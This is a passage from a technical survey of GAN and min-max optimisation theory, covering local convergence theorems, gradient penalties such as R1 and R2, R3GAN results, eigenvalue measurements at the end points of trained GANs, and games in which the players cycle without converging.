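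The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The generator matches the data exactly, and the discriminator gives 0 to all real data.
2. f″(0) is negative and f′(0) is not zero.
3. Every change of ψ alters some score on the real data to first order, and every change of θ gives the discriminator a nonzero gradient. The only exceptions are changes that lead to another equilibrium.
4. All generators near the equilibrium produce data in the same region as the real data.

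Without the exceptions, the third assumption makes R positive definite and Bᵀa nonzero for every a ≠ 0. Let (a, b) be an eigenvector of J with length 1. By the formula for zero-sum games, the real part of its eigenvalue is b\*Rb, which is positive unless b = 0. If b were 0, the lower row of J would give Bᵀa = 0, so a would also be 0, which is impossible for an eigenvector. So all eigenvalues of J have positive real parts, as in other games where one player's curvature is enough.

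Nagarajan and Kolter also bound the convergence rate. Let r and r_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of R, and let s be the smallest singular value of B. The non-real eigenvalues of J have real part at least r/2, and the real eigenvalues are at least rs²/(r·r_max + s²).

Neural networks usually have many parameter settings that compute the same function, so equivalent equilibria form a surface. J has zero eigenvalues along this surface, so strictly speaking none of its points is an LSSP. The players still converge to some point on the surface, because their drift along it is at most proportional to their distance from it. This distance shrinks exponentially, so the total drift stays small.

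In one of the paper's examples, the real data and the noise are both uniform between −1 and 1, with G(z) = θz and D(x) = ψx². The equilibrium is θ = 1 and ψ = 0. For the original GAN, R = 1/10 and B = 1/3, so J has eigenvalues 0.05 ± 0.33i and the players spiral in toward the equilibrium.

The Wasserstein version can cycle because f″ is zero, which makes R zero and leaves neither player's loss with curvature at the equilibrium. In the same example, L becomes ψ(θ² − 1)/3 and the eigenvalues are ±⅔i. The quantity ψ² + ½θ² − log θ stays constant along every trajectory, and its level curves are closed loops around the equilibrium.

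Nagarajan and Kolter propose to add c|∇_ψL|² to the generator's loss, with c > 0, and to leave the discriminator's loss unchanged. The generator then avoids positions from which the discriminator could improve quickly. This doesn't move the equilibrium, but the Jacobian there becomes

J = [[2cBBᵀ, B(I − 2cR)], [−Bᵀ, R]].

This penalty gives the generator's loss curvature in the generator's own parameters. The equilibrium is attracting if c is below 1/(2r_max), or for any positive c in the Wasserstein version. In the example with uniform data, setting c = 1 raises the real parts of the eigenvalues from 0.05 to 0.16 for the original GAN and from 0 to 0.44 for the Wasserstein version. In a preliminary experiment with data in eight clusters, a generator trained with this penalty quickly spread its output over all eight.

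### Data on a thin set

In the Dirac-GAN, g(x) = x, and x is 0 for all the real data, so R is zero. The appendix of *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* lists this game as an exception to the theorem and credits Mescheder with finding it.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* argues that image data cause the same problem. Real images probably occupy only a thin set in the space of possible pixel values. A discriminator can give 0 to every real image and still slope in directions that lead off this set. This slope does not affect R, but it drives the generator off the set. If the data spread out slightly around the set, R is very small but nonzero in these directions, and some eigenvalues lie close to the imaginary axis.

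The paper's remedy is either of two gradient penalties on the discriminator, R1 and R2. (These names have nothing to do with the matrix R.) Both equal ½γ times the average of |∇ₓD(x)|², which R1 takes over the real data and R2 over the generator's output. With a perfect generator the two averages run over the same distribution, and each penalty adds the same matrix γP to R, where

P = E[MMᵀ] and M contains the derivatives of ∇ₓD(x) in ψ.

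A change of ψ now lacks curvature only if it affects neither the scores nor the slopes on the real data, to first order.

With either penalty, the players converge exponentially from all nearby starting points if the learning rates are small enough, whether they move simultaneously or in turn. The proof no longer requires nearby generators to stay on the thin set where the data lie. It still requires that the generator can match the data and that the discriminator can detect every deviation from the data.

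The table gives the paper's verdicts on local convergence. "No" means that there is a counterexample, not that the method always fails.

| Method | Data spread over the whole space | Data on a thin set |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN without penalty | yes | no |
| Wasserstein GAN | no | no |
| WGAN-GP | no | no |
| DRAGAN | yes | no |
| Noise on all data | yes | yes |
| Consensus optimisation | yes | yes |
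| R1 or R2 | yes | yes |

WGAN-GP and DRAGAN also penalise the discriminator's slope, but they pull its size towards a positive target g₀ instead of zero. In the Dirac-GAN the WGAN-GP penalty is ½γ(|ψ| − g₀)², which has a sharp peak at ψ = 0. Each step therefore pushes ψ away from 0 by about ηγg₀, however close the players are to the equilibrium. In the Wasserstein GAN the discriminator's best slope jumps from one limit to the other whenever θ changes sign, which a fixed number of gradient steps can't follow.

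WGAN-GP nevertheless often works in practice. The supplement to *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* offers a partial explanation. If the Dirac-GAN has the discriminator D(x) = ψ₁x² + ψ₂x, every point with θ = ψ₂ = 0 is stationary. The players converge without any penalty when they start near one of these points with ψ₁ > 0, because D has its minimum at the real data there, which gives the generator's loss positive curvature.

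In experiments with two-dimensional data, runs without a penalty and runs with WGAN-GP ended at solutions of this kind. With R1 or R2, the discriminator became flat around the data, and the results were slightly better. On photographs in 1,000 classes and on large portraits, the generator trained without a penalty soon produced only a few kinds of image, while R1 kept training stable.

### When the generator cannot match the data

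Both theorems assume that some θ reproduces the data exactly (the "realisable" case). Nagarajan and Kolter also give a version without this assumption, but it requires a discriminator that is linear in ψ and outputs 0 on all real and generated data. This version therefore covers only mismatches that the discriminator can't detect. The later paper leaves the general case open.

The assumption of a perfect generator is doubtful for real GANs. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) point out in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that if "the data" means a finite training set, a perfect generator would only copy its examples. Common restrictions on the generator prevent even this copying.

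A GAN may have no Nash equilibrium if the generator can't match the data. One proof uses normally distributed data with variance above 1 and a generator that can shift standard normal noise but not stretch it. The best generator centres its output on the data, but this output is too narrow, so the discriminator learns to treat points far from the centre as real. If the discriminator then stayed fixed, the generator could do better by shifting its output to either side. This argument covers the original GAN and, with some restrictions, two Wasserstein versions. If the generator's output is too wide instead, the Wasserstein versions do have a Nash equilibrium.

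A similar game with three parameters shows what a mismatch does to gradient descent. Let the data have mean 0 and variance 2, let the generator produce θ + z with standard normal z, and let D(x) = ψ₁x + ψ₂x². With the Wasserstein loss and the R1 penalty, the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises

ψ₁θ + ψ₂(θ² − 1) − ½γ(ψ₁² + 8ψ₂²).

The only stationary point is θ = ψ₁ = 0 and ψ₂ = −1/(8γ). The generator's loss has curvature −1/(4γ) there, so the generator is at a maximum of its own loss, and the point is not a Nash equilibrium. J splits into the number 8γ for ψ₂ and the block

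[[−1/(4γ), 1], [−1, γ]]

for θ and ψ₁. The block's determinant is ¾, so the point is an LSSP exactly when γ − 1/(4γ) is positive, that is, when γ > ½. If the data had variance 1, the generator could match them and any positive γ would be enough. In this game the mismatch thus creates a minimum strength for the penalty. A weaker penalty works only if the discriminator learns more than 1/(4γ²) times as fast as the generator, which is possible because the point is a strict local minimax point.

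Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three kinds of GAN on two image datasets. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. In all six cases, the generator's loss fell quickly and its images deteriorated. At the equilibria of the two theorems, the frozen discriminator would be flat around the data, so a small change to the generator could not lower its loss. These runs therefore probably did not end at such an equilibrium, although the experiment doesn't show whether the generator was unable to match the data or had not finished training.

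### R3GAN

By the early 2020s diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps, had overtaken GANs in much of image generation. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, made GANs competitive again on several standard datasets. Their model, R3GAN, uses both R1 and R2 together with a "relativistic" loss that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed in 2018:

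L = E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))].

The discriminator now compares each generated image with a real one. With the original loss, the generator can do well while ignoring whole groups of real images, by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and generated ones. Comparing images in pairs is meant to prevent this.

In the Dirac-GAN the relativistic loss is f(ψθ), which differs from the original loss only by a constant, so the players circle as before. Huang and colleagues prove that R1 or R2 again gives local convergence. Their proof follows the earlier one closely and also assumes a perfect generator. Adding a constant to every score does not change the relativistic loss, so at equilibrium the discriminator may give any constant score to the data. In the matrix R, the covariance matrix of g replaces the average of ggᵀ. (Their printed formula for the eigenvalues of the Dirac-GAN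 lacks the square on f′(0).)

They then tested the loss on images made of three stacked handwritten digits, which come in 1,000 combinations:

| Loss | Combinations produced |
|---|---|
| Relativistic with R1 and R2 | 1,000 |
| Original with R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Relativistic with R1 only | training diverged |
| Original with R1 only | training diverged |

The local theorem can't explain the two failures. At the equilibrium, R1 and R2 have the same effect on J, so adding R2 to R1 is equivalent to doubling γ. But with the relativistic loss and R1 alone, training diverged for every γ between 0.1 and 100. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the start of training, when the generator's output is far from the data. R1 then does little to constrain the discriminator on generated images, and the discriminator's gradients on those images explode.

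R3GAN achieved these Fréchet inception distances on photographs (lower is better). The other columns give the best results that Huang and colleagues list for models that don't use a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Dataset and image width in pixels | R3GAN | Best other GAN | Best diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces), 256 | 2.75 | 3.78 | 4.98 |
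| FFHQ, 64 | 1.95 | 2.52 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 2.48 |
| ImageNet, 32 | 1.27 | 12.3 | 2.87 |
| ImageNet, 64 | 2.09 | 4.06 | 2.23 |

R3GAN generates an image in one pass through its network, while the diffusion models in the table need between 35 and 1,000 passes. StyleGAN-XL, a GAN whose discriminator uses a pre-trained ImageNet classifier, had a better Fréchet inception distance than R3GAN on all four datasets where the paper compares them. That metric also relies on such a classifier, which favours StyleGAN-XL. R3GAN's images were more varied on CIFAR-10, where its recall (the share of real images that resemble some generated image) was 0.57 and StyleGAN-XL's was 0.47. On ImageNet at 64 pixels, R3GAN's recall was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 of many diffusion models.

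The convergence theory accounts for only a small part of these scores. Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, an established GAN that scored 7.52 on faces after a short training run. Without its special features, it scored 12.46. The new loss improved this to 11.65, and modern network architectures then brought it down to 7.05. The loss contributed about 15% of the improvement, and even this share is not clearly due to the theorem, because the stripped-down model already used R1 and had its own local convergence guarantee.

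They argue that the stable loss made the better architectures possible. The failures with R1 alone support this, but the comparison on faces does not include the new architecture with the old loss. Training also relied on choices outside the theory, such as an adaptive optimiser and a γ that started ten times higher than it ended. The penalties did matter, however, since applying them only at every eighth step made training fail completely on the stacked digits and on several two-dimensional datasets.

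Later projects have reused the loss, often as one part of a larger system. *GAS* (2025) uses it to improve the sampling of diffusion models, and *AgentGarten* (2026) uses it to train a video model. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) combines a relativistic loss with approximate versions of R1 and R2. It also adds a small penalty to keep the scores near zero, because the relativistic loss doesn't fix their overall level and they could otherwise drift without limit. However, *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting R3GAN to fill gaps in time series.

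## Trained image generators whose end points were measured

The convergence theorems for GANs mostly describe equilibria with a perfect generator. Berard and colleagues trained ordinary GANs and computed the eigenvalues of J where training ended, to learn whether the rotation seen in toy games also occurs in practice and whether the usual training methods find local Nash equilibria. Most of the end points looked like LSSPs with strong rotation. But in every run the generator was at a saddle of its own loss, so none of these points was a local Nash equilibrium.

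The experiments used two losses, the non-saturating loss and WGAN-GP. With the non-saturating loss, the generator maximises the log-probability that the discriminator classifies its images as real, instead of minimising the log-probability that it classifies them as fake. This gives a poor generator stronger gradients, but the game is no longer zero-sum.

The experiments used three datasets: 10,000 numbers drawn from two normal distributions centred at 2 and −2, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the photographs of CIFAR-10. For the numbers, both networks had one hidden layer of 100 units and trained for 30,000 extragradient steps, each computed from all the data. The image networks trained with ExtraAdam, which adds a look-ahead to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each component of the gradient by its recent size.

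The end point of each run was the set of parameters that performed best during training. For images, this was the set with the highest inception score. The score is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and the images cover its classes evenly. On MNIST, the scores were 8.97 with the non-saturating loss and 9.46 with WGAN-GP, compared with 9.9 for real digits. On CIFAR-10, they were 7.33 and 7.65 respectively. The gradients were small at all the end points, so the players were close to a stationary point.

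For such networks, J is far too large to store, but automatic differentiation can compute its product with a vector, and a standard routine can use such products to find the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values. (The formula in the paper's appendix gives products with Jᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues.) The same method works for each player's Hessian.

With the non-saturating loss, the non-real eigenvalues of J lay close to the imaginary axis. With WGAN-GP they spread further to the right, which Berard and colleagues suggest may explain why WGAN-GP scored better. The discriminator's minimum was also much sharper with the non-saturating loss, and on CIFAR-10 the discriminator too ended at a saddle with that loss.

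### The path-angle

A second test needs only gradients. Draw a straight line from the initial parameters z₀ to the end point z₁, and at each point z_α = (1 − α)z₀ + αz₁ compare the line's direction with the direction in which the players would move:

c(α) = (z₁ − z₀)ᵀ(−v(z_α)) / (|z₁ − z₀| · |v(z_α)|).

This cosine is the path-angle. Berard and colleagues print the formula with v instead of −v, but their description of the plots fits −v. They let α exceed 1, so the line continues past the end point.

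A game with J = [[a, b], [−b, a]] and a > 0 shows how to read the plot. Suppose the line misses the stationary point by a small distance ε. At distance s along the line, counted as negative before the closest point and positive after it,

c = −(as + bε) / (√(a² + b²) · √(s² + ε²)).

If b is 0, the players only move inward, and c switches from about 1 to about −1 as the line passes the stationary point. If a is 0 and b is not, the players only circle, and c is near 0 far from the stationary point but rises to 1 or falls to −1 beside it, forming a bump. With both attraction and rotation, the plot shows a sign change and a bump. For large networks, c is much smaller than 1 in magnitude because most of the movement is perpendicular to the line.

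All six combinations of loss and dataset produced a bump. WGAN-GP on the two normal distributions gave a bump without a change of sign, as in pure rotation, while the image datasets gave both a bump and a change of sign. Berard and colleagues plotted the median over several good sets of parameters from late in training to make the plots less dependent on one end point.

A bump alone does not prove rotation, however. Suppose a single player minimises ½x² + 9xy + 50y², and the line runs along y = ε. Then c is about 0.11 far before the minimum, rises to 1 at x = −11.1ε, and ends near −0.11. The plot has a bump and a change of sign, although J is symmetric and nothing rotates. The bump comes from the very unequal curvatures, which are common in neural networks. Non-real eigenvalues are better evidence of rotation, because a symmetric J cannot have them.

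### A saddle that the other player rotates

How can a generator stay at a saddle of its own loss? Berard and colleagues explain this "dynamic stability" with a small game in which the generator chooses θ₁ and θ₂ and the discriminator chooses φ. Their losses are

L_G = (θ₂ − φθ₁ − 1)² − ½(θ₁ + φθ₂ − 1)² and L_D = φ(5θ₁ + 4θ₂ − 9).

At the stationary point (θ₁, θ₂, φ) = (1, 1, 0), the generator's loss curves upwards along θ₂ and downwards along θ₁. If φ stayed at 0, the generator could lower its loss by moving θ₁ in either direction. But φ determines the saddle's orientation, and φ changes in response to the generator.

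Suppose θ₁ rises slightly above 1. The generator's gradient pushes it further up. The discriminator's gradient is now positive, so φ falls, and a negative φ pushes θ₁ back down. The Jacobian is

J = [[−1, 0, −1], [0, 2, −2], [5, 4, 0]],

with the characteristic polynomial X³ − X² + 11X − 2. Its roots are about 0.18 and 0.41 ± 3.27i, so the point is an LSSP. The curvature along θ₂ is essential. If θ₂ were fixed at 1, the other two parameters would have the Jacobian [[−1, −1], [5, 0]], whose eigenvalues sum to −1, and they would spiral outward.

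The saddle also has to rotate fast enough. If the discriminator learns τ times as fast as the generator, the polynomial becomes X³ − X² + (13τ − 2)X − 2τ. By the Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check on the signs of the roots' real parts, the point is an LSSP exactly when τ > 2/11. This game has no upper limit on τ, although according to Gidel's lecture a saddle may become unstable if it rotates too quickly.

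The players do not converge from every starting point, because the game has a second stationary point at (45/41, 36/41, −1/9), about 0.19 away from the first. The eigenvalues there are about −0.17 and 0.59 ± 3.43i, so it is a strict saddle of the dynamics. Berard and colleagues concluded from a plot of the vector field that the players converge from any starting point.

### Were the end points really stable?

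The second stationary point also shows that computing only the largest eigenvalues can be misleading. Its two largest eigenvalues have positive real parts and large imaginary parts, so someone who computed only those two would report an LSSP with strong rotation and miss the small negative eigenvalue that makes the point unstable. Berard and colleagues computed only the largest eigenvalues for trained networks, so their evidence for stability does not rule out a small negative eigenvalue. Their evidence against Nash equilibria still holds, because one clearly negative eigenvalue of a player's Hessian is enough to show that a point is not a Nash equilibrium.

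Small eigenvalues with negative real parts are a realistic concern. *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* (2021) examines the spectrum of J while training a GAN small enough to make this feasible, with 16 hidden units in each network. The eigenvalues were both positive and negative, and their sizes spanned orders of magnitude. During training, they grew and their directions in the complex plane spread out. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024), which presents the same spectrum, defines the end of training as when the likelihood stops improving, so the end point need not be a stationary point.

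Strictly speaking, the networks trained on the two normal distributions could not reach an LSSP, because they have equivalent parameter settings of the kind that Nagarajan and Kolter allow for. Each hidden unit outputs the larger of its input and zero, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant doesn't change the network's output.

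Extragradient can hold the players at some points that repel simultaneous gradient descent. Govindaraju and Pandey report that Gidel gave this as the reason some of the largest eigenvalues had negative real parts in the WGAN-GP run on the two normal distributions.

Berard and colleagues also tried plain gradient descent on the two normal distributions, but it did not converge. Each step used all the data, so sampling noise cannot be the reason. They suspect that rotation prevents convergence. An LSSP may still have existed, since the steps may have been too long to converge to it. With an eigenvalue pair of 0.1 ± 10i, for example, gradient descent converges only if the step size is below 0.002, and their extragradient runs with the non-saturating loss used 0.1.

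The eigenvalues of J describe players with equal learning rates, but most of these runs used unequal ones. The discriminator's rate was a quarter of the generator's with the non-saturating loss on MNIST, and ten times the generator's with WGAN-GP on the two normal distributions. Adam's rescaling changes the dynamics further. In the rotating-saddle game, the point that is stable at equal rates would repel the players if the discriminator's rate were a tenth of the generator's.

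Stability also made little visible difference to the results. The WGAN-GP run with negative real parts performed about as well as the runs that seemed to reach LSSPs. When Berard and colleagues replaced ExtraAdam with Adam, training with the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10 also ended at an unstable point, but they report only slightly worse scores with Adam overall.

### Later measurements

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) examines the six smallest and six largest real eigenvalues in GANs with 32 units per hidden layer. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a solution of a game in which one player, here the generator, moves first. In zero-sum games its local version is the strict local minimax point, so the paper also computes Q + BR⁻¹Bᵀ, the curvature of the generator's loss after the discriminator's best reply.

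On data in four clusters, simultaneous descent with Adam ended near a point where this matrix and the discriminator's Hessian were positive definite, but the generator's Hessian was not. Such a point is a minimax point but not a Nash equilibrium. This classification is uncertain because the generator's eigenvalues were nearly zero. They would be exactly zero at an equilibrium with a perfect generator, so small eigenvalues of both signs could also mean that training stopped slightly short of such an equilibrium. On data in eight clusters, simultaneous descent cycled until the learning rates had fallen far enough, and then appeared to reach a Nash equilibrium.

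In *Combating Mode Collapse in GAN training*, Durall, Chatzimichailidis and colleagues (2020) approximated the whole spectrum of each player's Hessian for GANs trained on MNIST with the non-saturating loss. The discriminator reached a local minimum, while the generator remained at a saddle throughout. They did not compute J, so their results don't show whether the players were attracted to these points.

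They also linked the largest eigenvalues of both Hessians to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image. These eigenvalues began to rise after about 25 epochs (passes through the data), around the time the images became less varied. Removing the sharpest directions from each gradient prevented the collapse and raised the mean inception score from 4.30 to 7.14. But the generator was at a saddle with and without this change, so being at a saddle doesn't distinguish a good generator from a collapsed one.

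Farnia and Ozdaglar tested for a weaker kind of equilibrium. In their earlier test, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator further, which ruined its images. They now let the discriminator respond, but charged it for moving away from its trained state D. The generator therefore minimised

max over D′ of [V(G, D′) − ½p‖D′ − D‖²],

where V is the original objective and the squared distance ‖D′ − D‖² is the average squared difference between the two discriminators' slopes on the data. A point is a proximal equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of this modified game. A very large p gives back the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and p = 0 gives the global minimax solution. In the quadratic game −½x² + 2xy − y², with ordinary distance in y, the generator's curvature after the reply is −1 + 4/(p + 2), so the origin passes the test for p below 2.

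With p = 0.1, the objective changed little during further training of the generator, and the images kept their quality. This suggests that the trained generators were good choices as long as the discriminator could respond. Training on the modified objective from the start also improved inception scores on CIFAR-10, for example from 5.12 to 5.72 for one architecture. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) adopts proximal equilibria as a general notion of convergence for GANs.

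Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2025) made a less direct measurement in *Limited-Memory LRSGA*. They recorded the parameters of GANs during training on MNIST, reduced them to 40 dimensions and fitted a linear map from each recorded point to the next. The fitted dynamics diverge if the map's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value. This value was 2.81 for Adam, and 1.12 and 1.14 for two versions of their own method, which approximates a correction for rotation.

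The comparison used a learning rate of 0.15, which suited the new method but was 150 times Adam's best rate. Foglia and colleagues call 1.12 and 1.14 nearly marginal, although both differ from 1 by more than their tolerance of 0.05. A component that grew by 12% per interval would become more than 80,000 times as large in 100 intervals, but the parameters oscillated by only about one part in ten thousand. The fitted map therefore can't describe J accurately near the end point.

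The method produced better images of digits than Adam, with a Fréchet inception distance of about 13 compared with 19. But the correction for rotation does not seem to be the reason, because switching it off, which leaves simultaneous gradient descent, changed the distance only slightly.

### Is a stable point good enough?

Berard and colleagues conclude that a GAN may not need to reach a Nash equilibrium to perform well, and they doubt that a Nash equilibrium with good performance exists. Their scores support the first point, since the generators produced good images at saddle points. But none of the runs reached a Nash equilibrium, so the scores don't show whether one would produce better images.

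Researchers have had limited success finding Nash equilibria in GANs. *Local Saddle Point Optimization* (2018) adds steps along directions of negative curvature to the optimiser Adagrad. On a small MNIST GAN, the modified optimiser reached a point where the smallest eigenvalue of the minimising player's Hessian was zero. This is closer to a Nash equilibrium, but the method's theory requires positive eigenvalues.

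Jin and colleagues' defence of minimax points also covers a saddle in the generator's loss, if the discriminator's response removes what the generator would gain by leaving it. For the usual losses, the generator that does best against the best discriminator is the one whose data are closest to the real data. Fiez and Ratliff also found that their images improved when the discriminator learned moderately faster, which supports the defence in practice.

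The minimax argument can't justify every end point that Berard and colleagues found. In the CIFAR-10 run with the non-saturating loss, which still scored 7.33, the discriminator was at a saddle point, like the generator. It could have improved against the fixed generator, so the end point was not a solution of the game in which the generator moves first. For the other runs, they did not compute the curvature of the generator's loss with the discriminator's response taken into account, so those end points may or may not have been minimax points.

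Settling the question would require comparing different kinds of end point for the same networks and data. The eight-cluster experiment comes closest. Simultaneous descent apparently reached a Nash equilibrium, while a method in which the generator's update accounts for the discriminator's response reached a minimax-type point that was not a Nash equilibrium. The second method produced a good generator much sooner, but the training rule differed as well as the end point. A student in Gidel's 2021 course was told "We do not know" after asking whether Nash equilibria were worth seeking, given that models work well without them.

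## A game with one attracting equilibrium and orbits that never reach it

An LSSP attracts simultaneous gradient descent from some neighbourhood, but the players may start outside it. In the game with losses ½x² + xy − ⅓x³ and ½y² − xy, a second stationary point limits the basin of attraction. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructs a zero-sum game whose only stationary point is both an LSSP and a Nash equilibrium. With either player's strategy fixed, gradient descent always leads the other player to a best reply. But when both players update simultaneously, they circle the equilibrium forever without converging to it from an open set of starting points.

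### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

A loss f satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if there is a constant μ > 0 such that, for every z,

|∇f(z)|² ≥ 2μ(f(z) − min f).

The gradient can then vanish only at a global minimum. Along the gradient dynamics, f falls at the rate |∇f|², so the excess f − min f shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2μt). This holds even if f is not convex.

Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020), in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, extend the condition to zero-sum games. In the two-sided PL condition, f satisfies the inequality in x for every fixed y, −f satisfies it in y for every fixed x, and the constants μₓ and μ_y do not depend on what the other player does. One of their examples is

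x² + 3 sin²x sin²y − 4y² − 10 sin²y,

whose second derivative in x is −4 at x = y = π/2. Under the two-sided condition every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium, because a player whose gradient is zero is already at its global optimum against the other.

The PL condition is easy to check when each player chooses one number from a closed interval. Mourrat shows that a nonconstant, twice continuously differentiable function on an interval satisfies the condition exactly when its second derivative is positive wherever its first derivative is zero. A stationary point of a two-sided PL game is then a differential Nash equilibrium, unless one player's loss is constant in their own choice when the other player's choice is held fixed at that point. In a zero-sum game, every differential Nash equilibrium is an LSSP.

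### Closed orbits around the equilibrium

Near the origin, Mourrat's function is

f(x, y) = (γ/2)x² + xy − (γ/2)y², with γ ≈ 0.2531.

The Jacobian at the origin is [[γ, 1], [−1, γ]], with eigenvalues γ ± i. Players who start close enough to the origin spiral in, and their distance from it shrinks by a factor of about 5 per turn.

Further out, Mourrat deforms f by choosing its level lines first and its values afterwards. The players move in the direction (−f_x, f_y), where subscripts denote derivatives. This is the mirror image of the gradient, which is perpendicular to the level lines. The level lines therefore determine the paths of the players, and the values of f mainly determine their speed. In the outer region the level lines are tangent to the vector field

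w = (−x³ − x²y − xy² + ⅓y³, y³ − xy² + x²y + ⅓x³),

and a smooth transition connects them to the level lines of the quadratic function. This choice of w keeps the quantity

E = 3x⁴ + 4x³y + 6x²y² − 4xy³ + 3y⁴

constant along the players' paths. The gradient of E is 12(−w₁, w₂), so

dE/dt = 12(w₁f_x + w₂f_y) = 0,

because w is tangent to the level lines of f. Up to a constant factor, E equals (x + αy)⁴ + (y − αx)⁴ with α = √2 − 1, so its level lines are closed loops around the origin, shaped like tilted squares with rounded corners. Players who start on a loop in the outer region follow it forever.

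The deformed function must still satisfy the two-sided PL condition. In both regions, f_x vanishes only on the line y = −γx, and f_y only on the line x = γy. This requirement determines γ as the only real solution of T³ + T² + T = ⅓, the value that makes the lines of the two regions match. For each fixed y, f thus has a single stationary point in x, which Mourrat checks is a minimum with positive curvature. Likewise, for each fixed x, f has a single stationary point in y, which is a maximum with negative curvature.

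The gradient dynamics shrink small areas at the rate f_xx − f_yy, which is the sum of the two players' own curvatures. The area inside a closed orbit stays constant, so this sum must average zero over that region. It is 2γ, or about 0.51, at the origin, so it must be negative somewhere else inside the orbit, and there at least one player's loss curves downwards. The PL condition allows this away from the player's best reply.

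Making one player's loss strongly convex (with curvature above a fixed positive number everywhere) does not prevent the cycles. Mourrat replaces f with F = e^(βf)/β, which has the same level lines and therefore the same orbits. Its second derivative in x is

F_xx = (f_xx + βf_x²)e^(βf).

Where f_x is zero, f_xx is already positive, and elsewhere a large β makes the second term dominate. So F is strongly convex in x on the game's whole square, and it still satisfies the PL condition in y. By the area argument, it cannot also be strongly concave in y.

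In the plane, trajectories cannot cross a closed orbit. The basin of attraction of the origin therefore lies inside all these loops, and a Lyapunov estimate of the basin cannot extend beyond them. Mourrat notes that one can extend the game from the square to the whole plane by returning to the quadratic function far from the origin. Players who start far away then spiral inwards but cannot cross the loops.

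The theorem covers only continuous time. Mourrat expects the same result for finite steps and leaves the proof to future work, but a short argument is enough for simultaneous descent. E is strictly convex and −v is tangent to its level lines, so a step of any length from a point in the band of closed orbits increases E. In the whole-plane version, players who leave the band on its outer side may come back, but if η is small enough, they cannot cross it in one step. Players who start in the band therefore never reach the equilibrium.

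In *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow* (2026), Mourrat and Loucas Pillaud-Vivien prove a similar result for players who choose probability distributions instead of numbers, with an entropy term that rewards each player for spreading out its distribution. If the coupling is strong and the entropy term is small, the players can stay close to a cycle forever. This settled a problem that Wang and Chizat posed in 2024.

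### A cycle that shields a stable point

Mourrat's loops attract nothing, since neighbouring starting points lead to neighbouring loops. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, study cycles that attract the players although they contain no stationary point. One of their games is

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = ¼z² − ½z⁴ + ⅙z⁶.

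Its only stationary point is at about (0.08, 0.41), where J has eigenvalues of about 0.045 ± 0.91i, so the point is an LSSP. To see which players can reach it, let r be their distance from the origin. Then

½ · d(r²)/dt = 0.45x − ½r² + 2r⁴ − r⁶ + x²y²(3r² − 4).

The right-hand side is positive everywhere on the circle of radius 1.14 and negative everywhere on the circle of radius 2. The players therefore can't leave the ring between the circles once they are in it. Since the ring contains no stationary point, the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem implies that they approach a closed orbit. (The proof in the paper uses the circles r² = 4/3 and r² = 2, but at (1, 1), for example, the players move outwards.)

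A second closed orbit lies inside the inner circle. If time ran backwards, the players would move inwards across the circle and away from the LSSP, so they would approach a closed orbit between the circle and the LSSP. In forward time this orbit repels nearby trajectories, and those outside it cannot cross it to reach the LSSP. Trajectories that start more than 1.14 from the origin therefore cannot converge to the LSSP, even though no other stationary point attracts them.

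Hsieh and colleagues call the shielded point desirable, which is debatable. The second derivative of f in y is about 0.37 there, so y is at a local minimum of the function it is meant to maximise. The point is a strict local maximin point, which solves the game locally only if y moves first. The example still shows that we can infer little about an LSSP's basin from the eigenvalues at that point, and Mourrat's game shows that the same problem can occur at a Nash equilibrium.

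### Noisy gradients and other methods

Hsieh and colleagues prove that noise and several popular modifications of gradient descent don't generally let the players escape an attracting cycle. Their theorem covers simultaneous and alternating descent, extragradient methods and optimistic methods, all with noisy gradients. They assume that the noise averages to zero and has bounded variance, and that the step sizes shrink towards zero at a suitable rate but have an infinite sum. If the players start close enough to an attracting cycle and the steps are small enough, they converge to it with a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

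This happens because the methods differ less as the steps shrink. Extragradient evaluates the gradient at a point ηv away, which changes the gradient by an amount proportional to η. In the product game xy, this small correction determines whether the players spiral inwards or outwards, because the gradient dynamics themselves do neither. Near an attracting cycle, the dynamics pull the players towards it, and when η is small, the correction is too weak to overcome that pull.

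The same theorem shows that every LSSP attracts these methods with high probability when they start nearby. A companion result shows that if the noise pushes in every direction, the players converge to a repelling cycle with probability zero. In the shielded game they will therefore leave the inner cycle, but the result does not determine on which side. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that existing methods are very unlikely to find the shielded point. This is reasonable to expect for players who start outside the inner cycle, but not for those who start close to the point.

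In the paper's simulations, constant steps of 0.01 led to similar cycles. The optimiser Adam and its extragradient version also failed to reach the shielded point. The averaged iterates converged, but to a point that wasn't stationary. The paper left open whether such cycles occur in large GANs.

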